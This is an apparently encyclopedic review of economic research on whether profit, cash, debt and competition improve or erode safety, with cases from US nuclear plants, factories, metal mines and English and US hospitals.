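Hausman's explanation is that outages became much more expensive for the owners. A 1,000-megawatt reactor at full power produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. Davis and Wolfram use a typical wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour and a fuel cost of $7. The owner therefore loses

24,000 × ($60 − $7) = $1.27 million

for each day that the reactor is down. Wages and most other costs continue during an outage, so they do not reduce the loss. Picker, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, gives a profit of $120,000 for each extra hour at a typical plant, but that figure is for a plant with two such reactors and does not subtract the cost of fuel.

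Under cost-plus pricing, when a reactor goes offline, the utility has to run more expensive plants, but the state commission raises the utility's rates to cover the cost. A commission can refuse if it thinks the utility was careless, but this rarely happens, partly because it is hard to tell bad management from bad luck. If customers bear 95 percent of the loss, a day's outage costs the utility only about $64,000.

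Suppose a $5 million repair would reduce the chance of a 60-day outage from 15 percent to 5 percent. It would prevent six days of outage on average, which are worth $7.6 million to a company that sells at market prices, so the company would make the repair. The utility would gain only about $380,000. It may still make the repair, because customers would pay for the repair too, but it has little financial reason to look for such problems.

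In practice the contrast was less sharp, because by the end of 1990, 60 reactors in 16 states were under some kind of incentive scheme. From 1988, for example, Pacific Gas and Electric received a fixed price for each unit of electricity its Diablo Canyon plant generated, and the plant's output rose substantially.

A high electricity price gives plants that sell at market prices a strong reason to spend money on reliability, but less reason to take precautions that require a shutdown. If the price is steady, stopping for three days to inspect a reactor is profitable only if it prevents more than three days of outages later. A higher price raises the revenue lost during the inspection and the value of the prevented outages by the same proportion.

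Some hazards, such as a faulty backup generator, don't interrupt production, so they cost the owner nothing on an ordinary day. They still carry a financial risk because the NRC can close a plant it considers unsafe. A one-year closure would cost the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor about $460 million, so if neglecting the generator raises the chance of a closure by one percentage point, the expected loss is $4.6 million. Hausman stresses that the improvement in safety depends on a strong regulator with this power and might disappear if safety rules became less strict.

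The sales exposed reactors to competition but did not leave their owners short of cash. Coal and gas plants cost much more to run, so nuclear plants earned very large operating profits at market prices. If the price of electricity fell from $60 to $30, a day's outage would cost $552,000 instead of $1.27 million, and the incentive to prevent it would be less than half as strong. This evidence therefore does not show how reactor owners would have behaved if competition had made their profit margins thin.

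### The dispute over the safety gain

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reexamined the evidence on initiating events. After correcting what they considered errors in method and data, they found the sales had a much smaller and less significant effect. When they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was not statistically significant in any of their main tests. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same volume of the journal.

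Leaving out two years makes the estimate less precise, but probably not by enough to explain this result. By the end of 2009, the sold reactors had operated for a total of very roughly 380 years under their new owners, about a quarter of it in 2008 and 2009. Dropping a quarter of the data would widen the margin of error by only about 15 percent, which might hide a borderline effect but should not hide a strong, steady one. The new owners may have needed several years to improve their plants, in which case the benefit would appear mainly in the later years. Or 2008 and 2009 may have been unusually good years at the sold reactors by chance.

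The reanalysis casts doubt on whether market pricing made reactors safer, but it did not find that they became more dangerous, and it did not cover fires, enforcement or radiation exposure. The best reading is that output rose substantially without any visible loss of safety. This is significant because critics had expected owners to raise output by neglecting safety. A small deterioration cannot be ruled out, however, because initiating events are rare and researchers still disagree about how to count them.

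Restructuring did create one new hazard, which came from the grid and had little to do with how owners ran their plants. Reactors need electricity from the grid to cool their fuel after a shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid supply, a tsunami destroyed the backup generators, and three reactor cores melted. Tsai studied grid faults that shut down US reactors or cut off their outside power between 1990 and 2011 in *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety*. These faults became significantly more likely in regions where an independent organization had taken over the grid and ran a wholesale market.

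The extra faults came from unexpected disturbances as the new markets sent more power over longer distances, and the risk rose especially in summer, when demand is highest. Tsai did not find that grid companies had neglected maintenance. Reactor owners could do little about these faults. Because most of the reactors that were sold were in regions with such markets, grid faults may have hidden some of the improvement in how owners ran them.

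### Cost cutting at Northeast Utilities

The worst known case of cost cutting in this period was at a regulated utility, Northeast Utilities, which supplied electricity in New England and ran three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In the mid-1980s its managers expected deregulation and decided to make the company the region's cheapest supplier. Its nuclear plants were expensive to run, so managers restrained nuclear spending for about a decade, despite objections from employees, regulators and the public.

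MacAvoy and Rosenthal, in *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*, describe how Northeast Utilities' earnings, share price and executive pay rose while failures at its plants became more serious. In 1996 the NRC barred Millstone from operating until the company fixed it. The company later had to auction its power plants.

MacAvoy and Rosenthal (2001), in *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, argue that the company's managers ignored the risk of a long shutdown because it was in their interest to do so. The warnings were plain, and a long shutdown could destroy the value of the company's shares. But the managers' pay rewarded lower costs, while the losses from a shutdown would fall mostly on shareholders, customers and the public. The board of directors did not stop them. An expensive outage therefore encourages safety only if the people who set the maintenance budget share in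 the loss.

This is a single case, and MacAvoy and Rosenthal studied it because it ended in disaster. Other utilities may have cut costs in the same way without serious trouble. But the case shows that a company can neglect safety even when its profits aren't low. For much of the decade, Northeast Utilities would have looked like a successful company with a worsening safety record, and some of its success came from the savings that caused the problems. The case also shows that expecting competition can affect a company's safety years before competition arrives.

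Millstone also complicates the comparison between sold and unsold reactors. Ten US reactors had outages of more than a year in 1996–98, after the NRC became stricter, and utilities later sold seven of them. Two of the Millstone reactors reopened and were among those sold. Such reactors were likely to improve afterwards whoever owned them, which could make the sales look more beneficial than they were. Davis and Wolfram found a similar gain in output when they left out the reactors with long outages, so recovery does not explain that result, though it could still explain part of the apparent gain in safety.

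### Disasters, liability and plants near closure

No study of these reactors measures the risk of a meltdown directly. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer fires, violations and malfunctions are also less likely to have a catastrophe. This is plausible when the same poor maintenance causes both these problems and catastrophes. It is less convincing for defects in emergency equipment, because an owner could improve everyday reliability, and thus every measure in the data, while leaving that equipment in poor condition.

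The owner also would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe. The Price-Anderson Act limits owners' liability, which is already limited by their company's assets. The law required plants to maintain about $660 million in coverage when Dubin and Rothwell (1987) studied its effect on safety incentives in *Preparing for the Improbable*. Congress has since raised the amount considerably, but the worst accidents could still cost far more. An owner would also lose the reactor and its future profits, which gives the owner of a profitable plant a strong reason for caution. But neither loss reflects the harm to people living nearby, so Hausman thinks strict safety regulation will always be necessary.

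Future profits matter much less at a plant that is about to close. If a $10 million repair prevented two days of outages a year, at $1.27 million a day, it would pay for itself in about four years. An owner that expected to run the reactor for another twenty years would make the repair, but one that planned to close it in two years would not. Hausman warns that owners of plants near closure might skip repairs, which would make the NRC especially important. The studies of the sales provide little evidence about this danger, because no US reactor closed between 1998 and 2011.

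## Spare cash and the cost of lost output in mines and factories

A high electricity price rewards reactor owners for preventing breakdowns. In mines and factories, however, injuries rarely stop production for long, and training, inspections and repairs interrupt it more often. A high price for their output therefore raises the opportunity cost of safety while also bringing in cash, and profit figures reflect both effects. To separate the two, researchers have looked for firms that gained or lost cash while the value of their output stayed the same.

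### Debt, cash and injuries

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used government survey data on injuries at about 25,000 US workplaces from 2002 to 2009. The workplaces belonged to 2,251 companies and ranged from steelworks to shops. They averaged about 4 injuries a year per 100 workers.

When a company's debt increased by one standard deviation, or about 22 percent of its assets, its workplaces had about 5.6 percent more injuries the following year. The estimate controls for fixed differences between workplaces and for industry and state trends. Injuries were related to earlier debt but not to later debt, so the injuries probably did not cause the borrowing.

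The evidence on cash flow was weaker. In a simple comparison, companies with higher cash flow had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared once Cohn and Wardlaw added the same fixed effects and controls. Rose's estimate for airlines, by contrast, became stronger with fixed effects. Lasting differences between companies, such as better management, may explain the simple link. But a company's cash flow also tends to rise when business is good and managers have more reason to hurry, and the harm from hurrying could hide any benefit from the cash.

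Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress gave companies a one-time chance to bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent, and they brought back $312 billion. In late 2007 credit markets froze, which hurt companies with a lot of debt due within a year. Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, then fell back to the $40s in 2009. High prices gave oil companies cash that they could spend on their other businesses.

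For each event, the researchers matched the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and estimated the effect using difference-in-differences. The table gives the estimates as a percentage of the average injury rate.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Cash | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday | 949, at companies with foreign profits | more | 2.4% lower |
| Financial crisis | 575, at companies with much debt due | less | 2.8% higher |
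| Doubling of the oil price | 150 non-oil workplaces of oil companies | more | 2.2% lower |

The injury rate moved in the expected direction each time. Cohn and Wardlaw calculate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow, about 15 percent of a company's assets, would reduce injuries by 8.7 percent based on the tax holiday, 11.9 percent based on the crisis and 8.4 percent based on oil prices. The crisis figure seems too high, since their reported coefficient implies only about 9 percent.

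These effect sizes are all rough, because the researchers had to estimate how much cash each event gave or took away. The results also depend on the statistical model. In a version that treats injuries as counts, the effects of the tax holiday and the crisis are about 7 percent each, and the effect of a doubling in the oil price is about 25 percent, more than ten times the figure in the table.

The crisis provides the weakest comparison. About 59 percent of the affected workplaces were in consumer industries, compared with 21 percent of the unaffected ones, and injury trends in the two groups already differed before the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw repeated the test with groups matched on one characteristic at a time, including the earlier trend, and the estimate stayed positive every time. The oil test relies on only 19 companies, and expensive oil may affect their other plants directly by raising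 the cost of fuel and materials. In the tax holiday test, the groups were well matched and had similar earlier trends, but the main estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. Still, the three events affected different companies, so it is hard to think of one flaw that would explain all the results.

The tax holiday also reduced injuries most at companies with more debt, as expected if a shortage of cash had limited spending on safety. The estimates imply that a company with debts equal to half its assets had about 10 percent fewer injuries after the windfall, while a company with no debt had about 2 percent more.

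Wardlaw's explanation, in Insurance Journal's *How Employer Cash Flow Impacts Workplace Safety* (2016), is that debt payments come due every quarter, while the costs of injuries are harder to value and arrive over a longer period. These costs include lawsuits, lower productivity and difficulty keeping workers. Lenders can also pressure a company directly. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) studies companies that broke the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more power over their operations. It concludes that lenders' interference and demands for cost cuts can make working conditions worse.

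Neglecting safety may cost a company more than it saves. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury lowers a company's market value by about $99,000. If so, companies that are short of cash may be skipping precautions that would pay for themselves. But this figure is uncertain too, because badly managed companies could have both more injuries and lower market values.

### Environmental spills

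Cash also seems to help prevent harm to people outside the firm. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) matched reports of oil and chemical spills from 1990 to 2012 to the companies responsible. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow was associated with about 2 percent fewer spills in the same year and about 3 percent fewer in the next.

Spills caused by workers' mistakes responded mainly to the current year's cash flow, while spills caused by equipment failure responded mainly to the previous year's. This makes sense because overworked or poorly supervised employees can make mistakes immediately, but neglected machines take time to break.

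Cohn and Deryugina also used the tax holiday and the financial crisis. Companies with foreign profits had fewer spills after the tax holiday, but the drop was clear only in the third year. Companies with a lot of debt due had more spills in 2009 and 2010, though not in 2008. When the researchers compared only companies in the same industry, the crisis result persisted, but the tax-holiday result shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

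Their model explains why good business prospects can make a firm less safe even if its precautions never interrupt production. A firm divides its money between production, K, and spill prevention, M. It has some cash of its own and has to raise the rest from outsiders, and each further dollar it raises costs more than the last. The firm does best when

F′(K) = −P′(M) × S = 1 + C′,

where F′(K) is the return on another dollar of production, P(M) is the probability of a spill, S is what a spill would cost the firm and C′ is the extra cost of raising another dollar. The middle term is therefore the expected loss that another dollar of prevention avoids.

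If the firm has more cash of its own, C′ falls and it spends more on both production and prevention. If its prospects improve but its cash does not, it spends more on production, which raises C′ and leads it to cut prevention. Cohn and Deryugina found some support for this second prediction. A one-standard-deviation increase in sales growth was associated with about 1.6 percent more spills.

In this model, growth harms safety only when a firm is short of cash, because a firm that can fund everything doesn't have to cut prevention when a new opportunity appears. Spare cash doesn't remove the opportunity cost of safety, though, because even a very rich firm loses output when it stops work for a precaution.

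### Does debt make firms careful?

More debt sometimes goes with better safety. Filer and Golbe (2003), in *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety*, studied thirteen US industries from 1972 to 1987, using records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Among firms with the lowest operating margins, a higher margin went with safer plants, which fits the idea that cash helps. But when margins were fairly low, firms with more debt also had safer plants. Fear of bankruptcy may have made their managers more careful, or lenders may have watched them more closely.

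The debt result depends heavily on the method. An earlier version of the study, Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, used 5,492 inspections at 793 plants. In the initial analysis, more debt went with more serious violations at profitable firms. Once Golbe and Filer controlled for lasting differences between plants, more debt went with fewer violations, especially when margins were low.

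Golbe and Filer allowed for those differences by using random effects, a method that assumes the differences are unrelated to a firm's debt. But they explain the change in their result by suggesting that firms with more debt tend to own plants that are more prone to violations. If that is true, the assumption fails. Cohn and Wardlaw used fixed effects, which do not require this assumption, and that is a reason to trust their debt result more.

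Violations also measure something different from injuries. A company under pressure might buy the machine guards that inspectors check but spend less on training, which is harder to inspect. It could then have fewer violations and more injuries.

### What a higher metal price does to a mine

Injury rates across the whole economy tend to rise in booms, although they should fall if cash makes work safer. Charles, Johnson and colleagues investigated this puzzle in US metal mines in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (2022). Metal prices are useful for this because they depend on world markets, and no single mine can change them.

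In their model, the number of accidents, A, depends on three things: output q, safety training T and safety equipment E. Accidents increase with output, partly because a mine that produces more has to dig in more dangerous places. Training and equipment reduce accidents, but training takes up working time, so a mine that produces more trains less. The mine chooses output and equipment to maximize

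pq − κA − RE,

where p is the metal's price, κ is what an accident costs the mine and R is the cost of equipment. R is lower for a mine in good financial health, because it can borrow more cheaply.

The effect of a price rise on accidents is then

dA/dp = (∂A/∂q)(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂T)(dT/dq)(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂E)(dE/dp).

The first term is the increase in accidents from producing more, the second is the increase from training less, and the third is the reduction from buying more equipment. Suppose a price rise causes three more accidents through higher output and two more through less training, but prevents one through better equipment. The mine then has four more accidents than before. If it had received the same financial help without a price rise, it would have had no reason to produce more or train less, and it would have had one fewer accident than before.

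That last prediction assumes that equipment does not change how dangerous it is to work faster. If better equipment makes fast work less risky, a mine with more cash may speed up, which offsets some or all of the safety gain. Charles and colleagues show in an appendix that more cash could then either improve or worsen safety.

#### Injuries and violations after a price rise

Charles and colleagues combined prices for 16 metal commodities from 1983 to 2015 with records of injuries and inspections at about 1,750 mines. A 1 percent price rise led to 0.15 percent more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter. At that rate, a 30 percent price rise would lead to about 4 percent more injuries per worker. Future prices were not associated with current injuries, as one would expect if higher prices were causing the extra injuries.

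Inspectors also found 0.13 percent more safety violations after a 1 percent price rise. Violations they blamed on a high degree of negligence by the mine's operator increased by 0.05 percent. Managers therefore seem to have given safety less attention, so hurried workers are probably not the whole explanation.

Some of the extra injuries came from hiring. The number of injuries rose by about 0.15 percent among workers who had been at the mine for less than six months, but by only about 0.05 percent among longer-serving workers. Injuries also appeared to rise more in underground mines than in surface mines, although the difference is only marginally significant. Underground mines can dig into unstable ground that is worth mining only when prices are high, so some of the added danger comes from where people work, even if managers are as careful as before.

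The increase in injuries *per worker* is less certain than its small standard error suggests. After a 1 percent price rise, total working hours rose by 0.33 percent but total injuries by only 0.14 percent, which would seem to mean fewer injuries per hour. The figures are not directly comparable, however. Because many mines have no injuries in a given quarter, the researchers added a small number before taking logarithms, which can affect injury totals and injury rates differently.

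The evidence that total injuries rose is stronger, because the increase also appears in a count model that can handle zeros, although it is significant there only at the 10 percent level. So it is reasonably clear that more people got hurt when prices rose, but less clear how much more dangerous each hour of work became. The violations are separate evidence that safety effort fell.

These results concern profit and price, not market power. Each mine faced many competitors around the world but could sell as much metal as it liked at the world price. A mine that stopped for a week of repairs would lose a week's output at the current price, but not its customers. High prices can therefore discourage precautions even when a firm does not fear falling behind its competitors.

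### Cash from a sister mine

To isolate the effect of cash, Charles and colleagues studied companies that own mines producing different metals. Suppose a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine. If the price of silver rises and the price of gold doesn't, the company has more money to spend at the gold mine, but an hour of lost production there costs the same as before.

The test covered 336 mines belonging to 79 companies. Injuries at a mine fell by 0.021 percent when the average price of the metals from the company's other mines rose by 1 percent, but increased by 0.119 percent when the price of the mine's own metal rose by 1 percent. If the prices of all the company's metals rose by 10 percent together, injuries at the mine would increase by about 1 percent, because a decrease of up to 0.2 percent from the other metals would partly offset the 1.2 percent increase from its own.

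This test depends on the parent company passing the money on, and Charles and colleagues had no data on whether it did. A parent could pay the extra profit to shareholders or spend it on expanding the silver mine, where each dollar now earns more. It could even take money from the gold mine to fund that expansion. Owen Lamont found in 1997 that oil companies cut investment in their other businesses after oil prices collapsed in 1986, which is some evidence that companies share money between businesses. But it does not show that mining companies share their gains, or that their mines spend the money on safety.

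The speed of the effect is another reason for doubt. It appeared within one quarter, and prices from two to four quarters earlier had no additional effect. A mine can replace a dangerous cable in a few weeks, but a company usually takes longer to budget extra money and spend it on new machinery. Cohn and Deryugina found that changes in cash took two or three years to affect spills.

A company might also move work toward the mine whose metal has the higher price. The gold mine would then have fewer injuries because people did less work there. Charles and colleagues tried to rule this out by using only sister mines in other counties, where moving workers would be harder, and the estimate hardly changed. They also repeated the test with the price of a random metal that the company did not produce, and found no effect. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but a company could still move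 equipment or managers' attention between counties.

A comparison with mines that have no sister mines provides further support. They cannot get cash from elsewhere in the company, so a higher price should relieve their shortage of money more than it would at mines in larger companies, and increase injuries less. After a 1 percent price rise, injuries rose by about 0.07 percent at these mines, compared with about 0.16 percent at mines in larger companies. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and larger companies may differ in other ways.

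The sister mines and the three cash shocks both indicate that extra cash makes work safer when the value of speed stays the same. A boom also brings in cash, but it makes each hour of output worth more, and in these mines the second effect was stronger.

The two effects have different implications for inspectors. Wardlaw suggested that OSHA consider companies' finances when deciding what to watch, which would direct its attention to struggling companies. Charles and colleagues suggest that regulators might vary enforcement with demand, which would mean stricter enforcement at mines when metal prices are high. An agency that looked only for companies in financial trouble could miss a very profitable mine that was neglecting precautions to maximize output.

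### Pressure from investors

Managers may also hurry when their company has enough cash but is about to disappoint investors. Missing stock analysts' earnings forecast by even a small amount can be costly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22 percent when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent per share below the forecast.

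Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found more injuries at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured each year in the first group, compared with one in 27 in the second, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimated that the injury rate was 5 to 15 percent higher in periods when a company just met its forecast.

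The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in spending that managers can postpone, such as training. Similarly, Madsen found that airlines had the most accidents when their profits were close to target.

Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight is weak and few workers in the industry belong to unions. Managers at these companies also discuss safety more often in calls with investors. This is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's findings, because analyst coverage could make a company safer in most quarters and still encourage shortcuts when its earnings are close to the analysts' forecast.

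Private equity buyouts change both a company's debt and the pressure it faces from investors. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after buyouts of publicly traded US companies. A private equity firm usually buys a company largely with borrowed money, which the company itself then has to repay, so injuries should have increased if debt were all that mattered.

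One possible reason is that a buyout takes a company off the stock market, so it no longer has to meet quarterly forecasts. The new owners may also bring in better managers, or they may choose companies that can handle more debt without cutting corners. The study shows that a company can take on a lot of debt and still reduce injuries if its owners and management change at the same time, but not that borrowing makes companies safer.

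## Market concentration and patient deaths in hospitals

The studies of mines and factories mostly measure the effect of money. Hospitals provide better evidence on market power, because some towns have one hospital while some cities have many, and several reforms have abruptly changed the competition between them. Hospital deaths are also common enough to study, whereas an airline may go years without a fatal accident. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) reports that the average English hospital in its sample admitted 361 emergency heart attack patients a year. About 13 percent of the older patients died there within four weeks, which would be roughly 48 deaths a year.

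### Why researchers count heart attack deaths

Heart attacks are common and easy to diagnose, and prompt, competent treatment clearly improves survival. They also kill enough patients to reveal differences between hospitals. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) reports that 11.7 percent of emergency heart attack patients in England died within 30 days in 2008, compared with 0.2 percent of patients who had a planned hip replacement.

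The main advantage of measuring heart attack deaths is that these patients have little choice of hospital. If they could choose, the sickest might travel to the best hospitals, raising those hospitals' death rates. An ambulance usually goes to the nearest hospital, so good and bad hospitals receive more similar patients.

*Hospital Competition, Quality, and Expenditures in the US Medicare Population* (Colla, Bynum and colleagues, 2018) points out that competition should improve care most where treatment is profitable and patients respond to quality. Treating heart attacks is profitable for US hospitals, but doing it well attracts few extra patients. If competition reduces heart attack deaths, it probably does so by improving the whole hospital, for example through better management.

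Cooper and colleagues rely on this argument because the English hospitals they studied competed only for planned treatment. The correlation they cite between a hospital's death rates from heart attacks and from all causes is modest, at 0.33. In *Competition in health care*, a review of the English evidence, Propper (2018) cites a comparison of 16 measures of hospital quality in which no two had a correlation above 0.32. A hospital that treats heart attacks well may therefore be mediocre in many other respects.

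### Competition at fixed and flexible prices

The effect of competition on quality depends on who sets the price. Suppose a government pays hospitals a fixed price p for each patient. If a hospital offers quality q, treats N(q) patients and spends c(q) on each, its profit is

(p − c(q)) × N(q).

A small improvement in quality pays for itself if

(p − c) × N′ > c′ × N.

The left side is the profit from the extra patients the improvement attracts, and the right side is the extra cost of treating existing patients. Nearby rivals make N′ larger because more patients can switch.

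Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, receives £5,000 for each and spends £4,000 on each one's treatment. An improvement that adds £50 per patient would cost £50,000 for the existing patients. Each new patient would bring in £950 after costs, so the hospital would need 53 more patients to profit from the improvement. A city hospital might attract 100 from its rivals, while the only hospital in a rural county might attract 10.

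This reasoning assumes that the price exceeds the cost of treatment. If the government paid only £3,900, the hospital would lose money on every new patient and have no financial reason to attract any. Gaynor (2006) concludes in *What Do We Know About Competition and Quality in Health Care Markets?* that, in theory, competition raises quality when regulated prices exceed the cost of treating another patient, but could raise or lower it when hospitals set their own prices.

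When hospitals set their own prices, they can also attract business by charging less. If buyers can compare prices and waiting times but not death rates, a hospital may fund a lower price by cutting staff or training that buyers don't see. Removing competition would not necessarily fix this. Spence showed that a monopolist that sets its own price can also choose too little quality.

*Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1999) cites economic models of airlines under fare control. In these models, airlines with more competitors offered more service because they could not compete on fares. Competition may have improved safety less, since passengers can't easily see it.

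### Heart attacks among US Medicare patients

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays hospitals largely fixed prices. Kessler and McClellan studied almost all non-rural elderly Medicare patients who entered a hospital with a new heart attack in 1985, 1988, 1991 and 1994. Their study, published in 2000, became the model for much later research.

Actual market shares are a poor measure of competition because they partly depend on quality. An excellent hospital may draw patients from far away, so it appears to compete in a large market with many rivals. It may also take most of the local patients and look like a monopoly. Kessler and McClellan avoided this problem by predicting each patient's choice of hospital based on the patient's characteristics, the distance to each hospital and the type of hospital. They then calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from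 the predicted shares and used fixed effects for postal areas.

Before 1991, treatment cost less in the least competitive areas, and death rates there were somewhat higher, though mostly not significantly so. From 1991, these areas were clearly worse for patients. Patients in the least competitive quarter of the market, where the index averaged 6,350, were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive quarter, where it averaged 1,770. The difference equals about 4.4 percent of the average death rate in 1994. Hospital spending per patient was also about 8 percent higher in the least competitive quarter. Patients in the least competitive areas had more repeat heart attacks too, so the lower death rate in competitive areas didn't come only from keeping very frail people alive a little longer.

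Kessler and McClellan attribute part of the change to the growth of managed care, private insurance that bargains with hospitals and limits which ones patients can use. Competition reduced spending most where managed care was common. The evidence that managed care increased competition's effect on deaths is weaker, because the difference between areas with more and less managed care was not statistically significant.

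Other US studies have had mixed results. According to Gaynor and colleagues, Kessler and Geppert found in 2005 that concentration raised deaths among high-risk heart attack patients but not low-risk ones, and Mukamel and colleagues found in 2001 that it had no effect on Medicare deaths from all causes. In 2003, Gowrisankaran and Town found the opposite of Kessler and McClellan's result. In the Los Angeles area, Medicare patients with heart attacks or pneumonia died more often where hospitals had more rivals. They suspected that Medicare paid Californian hospitals too little for heart attack care. If so, their result fits the theory, because a hospital has no reason to improve care to attract patients who lose it money.

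### England's experiment with negotiated prices

The National Health Service (NHS) provides tax-funded care that is free to patients. In 1991 the government separated the local bodies that bought hospital care from the public hospitals that supplied it, and told the hospitals to compete for contracts. Buyers and hospitals negotiated prices and numbers of patients. Contracts covered waiting times but generally no other aspect of quality, and no figures were available for comparing hospitals' death rates.

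*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that competition in this market was associated with more heart attack deaths and shorter waits. It concluded that hospitals had cut aspects of quality that buyers couldn't see in order to improve waiting times, which were visible to buyers.

The timing supports this conclusion. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. In an earlier version of the study, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) based their measure of competition on the hospitals within a 30-minute drive. They found that the gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995. A permanent difference between cities and the countryside would not explain why the gap grew and shrank with government policy.

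The extra deaths more than canceled out the gains from better medical technology, which Hospital Healthcare Europe put at 7 percent. However, Propper and colleagues noted in 2003 that hospitals might have moved effort from emergencies to treatments for which patients could choose another hospital. If so, average quality could have risen even though more heart attack patients died.

### The English reform of 2006

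The Labour government elected in 1997 ended this competition but later brought it back in a different form. From January 2006, family doctors had to offer patients who needed planned treatment a choice of five hospitals. The government set a national price for almost every kind of treatment, so hospitals could no longer win patients by charging less. It also gave patients and their doctors more information about quality.

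These were public hospitals, but their managers had reasons to compete. Hospitals lost income when they lost patients, and the government could replace the managers of hospitals that did badly. Well-run hospitals could gain more independence and keep their surpluses.

Gaynor and colleagues compared 2003 with 2007. The reform applied to all of England, so no hospital could serve as an untouched control. Instead, they tested whether quality improved more where patients had more hospitals to choose from. Their model is

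q = a + t + βTH + γH + δX,

where q is the logarithm of a hospital's death rate, H is the logarithm of its concentration index, T is 1 in 2007 and 0 in 2003, and X covers patients' ages, staffing and local health. The terms a and t are effects for each hospital and year. The coefficient β measures how far the link between concentration and deaths changed after the reform.

The estimate of β for heart attack deaths is 0.246, so a hospital in a market that was 10 percent less concentrated had about 2.5 percent fewer deaths as a result of the reform. At the average death rate, that is a third of a percentage point. Deaths from other causes also fell more in competitive markets, patients went home sooner, and spending did not rise. Hospitals with many rivals apparently found ways to improve without spending more, as one would expect if some managers had been making less effort than they could.

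The heart attack result depends heavily on the control variables. Without them, β falls to 0.113 with a standard error of 0.080, too imprecise to rule out zero. The estimate for deaths from all causes remains distinguishable from zero without controls, at 0.095, more than three times its standard error.

Cooper and colleagues used records of about 433,000 heart attack patients from 2002 to 2008 and looked for a change in the trend. They measured competition as −ln(H), where H ranges from 0 to 1. For n hospitals of equal size, H is 1/n and the measure is ln(n), so a monopoly has a value of zero.

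After they adjusted for patients' characteristics, death rates had been falling at about the same speed in competitive and uncompetitive markets before the reform. From mid-2006 they fell faster in the competitive ones, by 0.0014 a quarter for each unit of the measure. Going from two equal hospitals to four raises the measure by ln(4) − ln(2), or 0.69, so the death rate would fall faster by

0.69 × 0.0014 × 4 = 0.0039,

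or 0.39 percentage points, each year.

Cooper and colleagues estimate that the reform prevented about 300 heart attack deaths a year. This estimate assumes that without the reform, death rates everywhere would have fallen only as fast as they did in places with one hospital. But the national heart attack death rate, unadjusted for patients' characteristics, fell by about 0.56 percentage points a year in both 2002–05 and 2006–08. The reform may have sustained a decline that would otherwise have slowed, or uncompetitive areas may have fallen behind for some other reason. The evidence that a gap opened between competitive and uncompetitive areas is therefore stronger than the estimate of lives saved.

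### The dispute over the English results

The government was then planning another NHS reform, and the findings became part of a political argument. Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues (2011) attacked them in *The Lancet* in *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives*. Critics wrote in a London School of Economics blog post that the claims had "no scientific basis".

Ten of the researchers, including Bloom and Cooper, replied to the *Lancet* article point by point in *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)*. They accused the critics of ideological opposition to competition. They also noted that some of their own group had helped persuade the government to drop price competition from its bill, partly because of the deaths linked to it in the 1990s. Propper co-wrote both the study that found that link and one of the studies favorable to competition, so a simple preference for markets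 does not explain the results.

One objection was that too few patients had used their new right to choose. In a survey after the reform, 49 percent knew they had a choice and 30 percent went to a hospital other than their local one. Bloom and colleagues replied that hospitals can respond to the mere threat of losing patients, and that patients did move toward hospitals with lower death rates and shorter waits.

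Critics also suggested that the improvement came from the spread of angioplasty, a procedure that reopens blocked arteries, because hospitals in competitive areas might have adopted it sooner. Cooper and colleagues had adjusted for whether each patient had the procedure. When Gaynor and colleagues adjusted for how well hospitals followed recommended heart attack treatment, the estimated benefit of competition grew.

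The most difficult objection is that hospitals with many rivals are mostly in or near large towns, where something else may have changed after 2006. Cooper and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between urban and rural trends, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference as large as the effect they attributed to competition. In a more convincing test, they replaced their measure of hospital competition with one of competition among secondary schools, which is also greater in cities, and the effect almost vanished.

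Gaynor and colleagues compare only 2003 with 2007, so their estimate of the reform's effect would also include any improvement in competitive areas between 2003 and the start of patient choice. Death rates in those areas were higher than elsewhere before the reform, and hospitals there may already have been recovering from the 1990s. A similar comparison of 2001 with 2003 showed no such recovery, but it could not detect one that began later. Cooper and colleagues' quarterly data are better evidence on this point, but in their year-by-year estimates only the change in 2007 was statistically significant.

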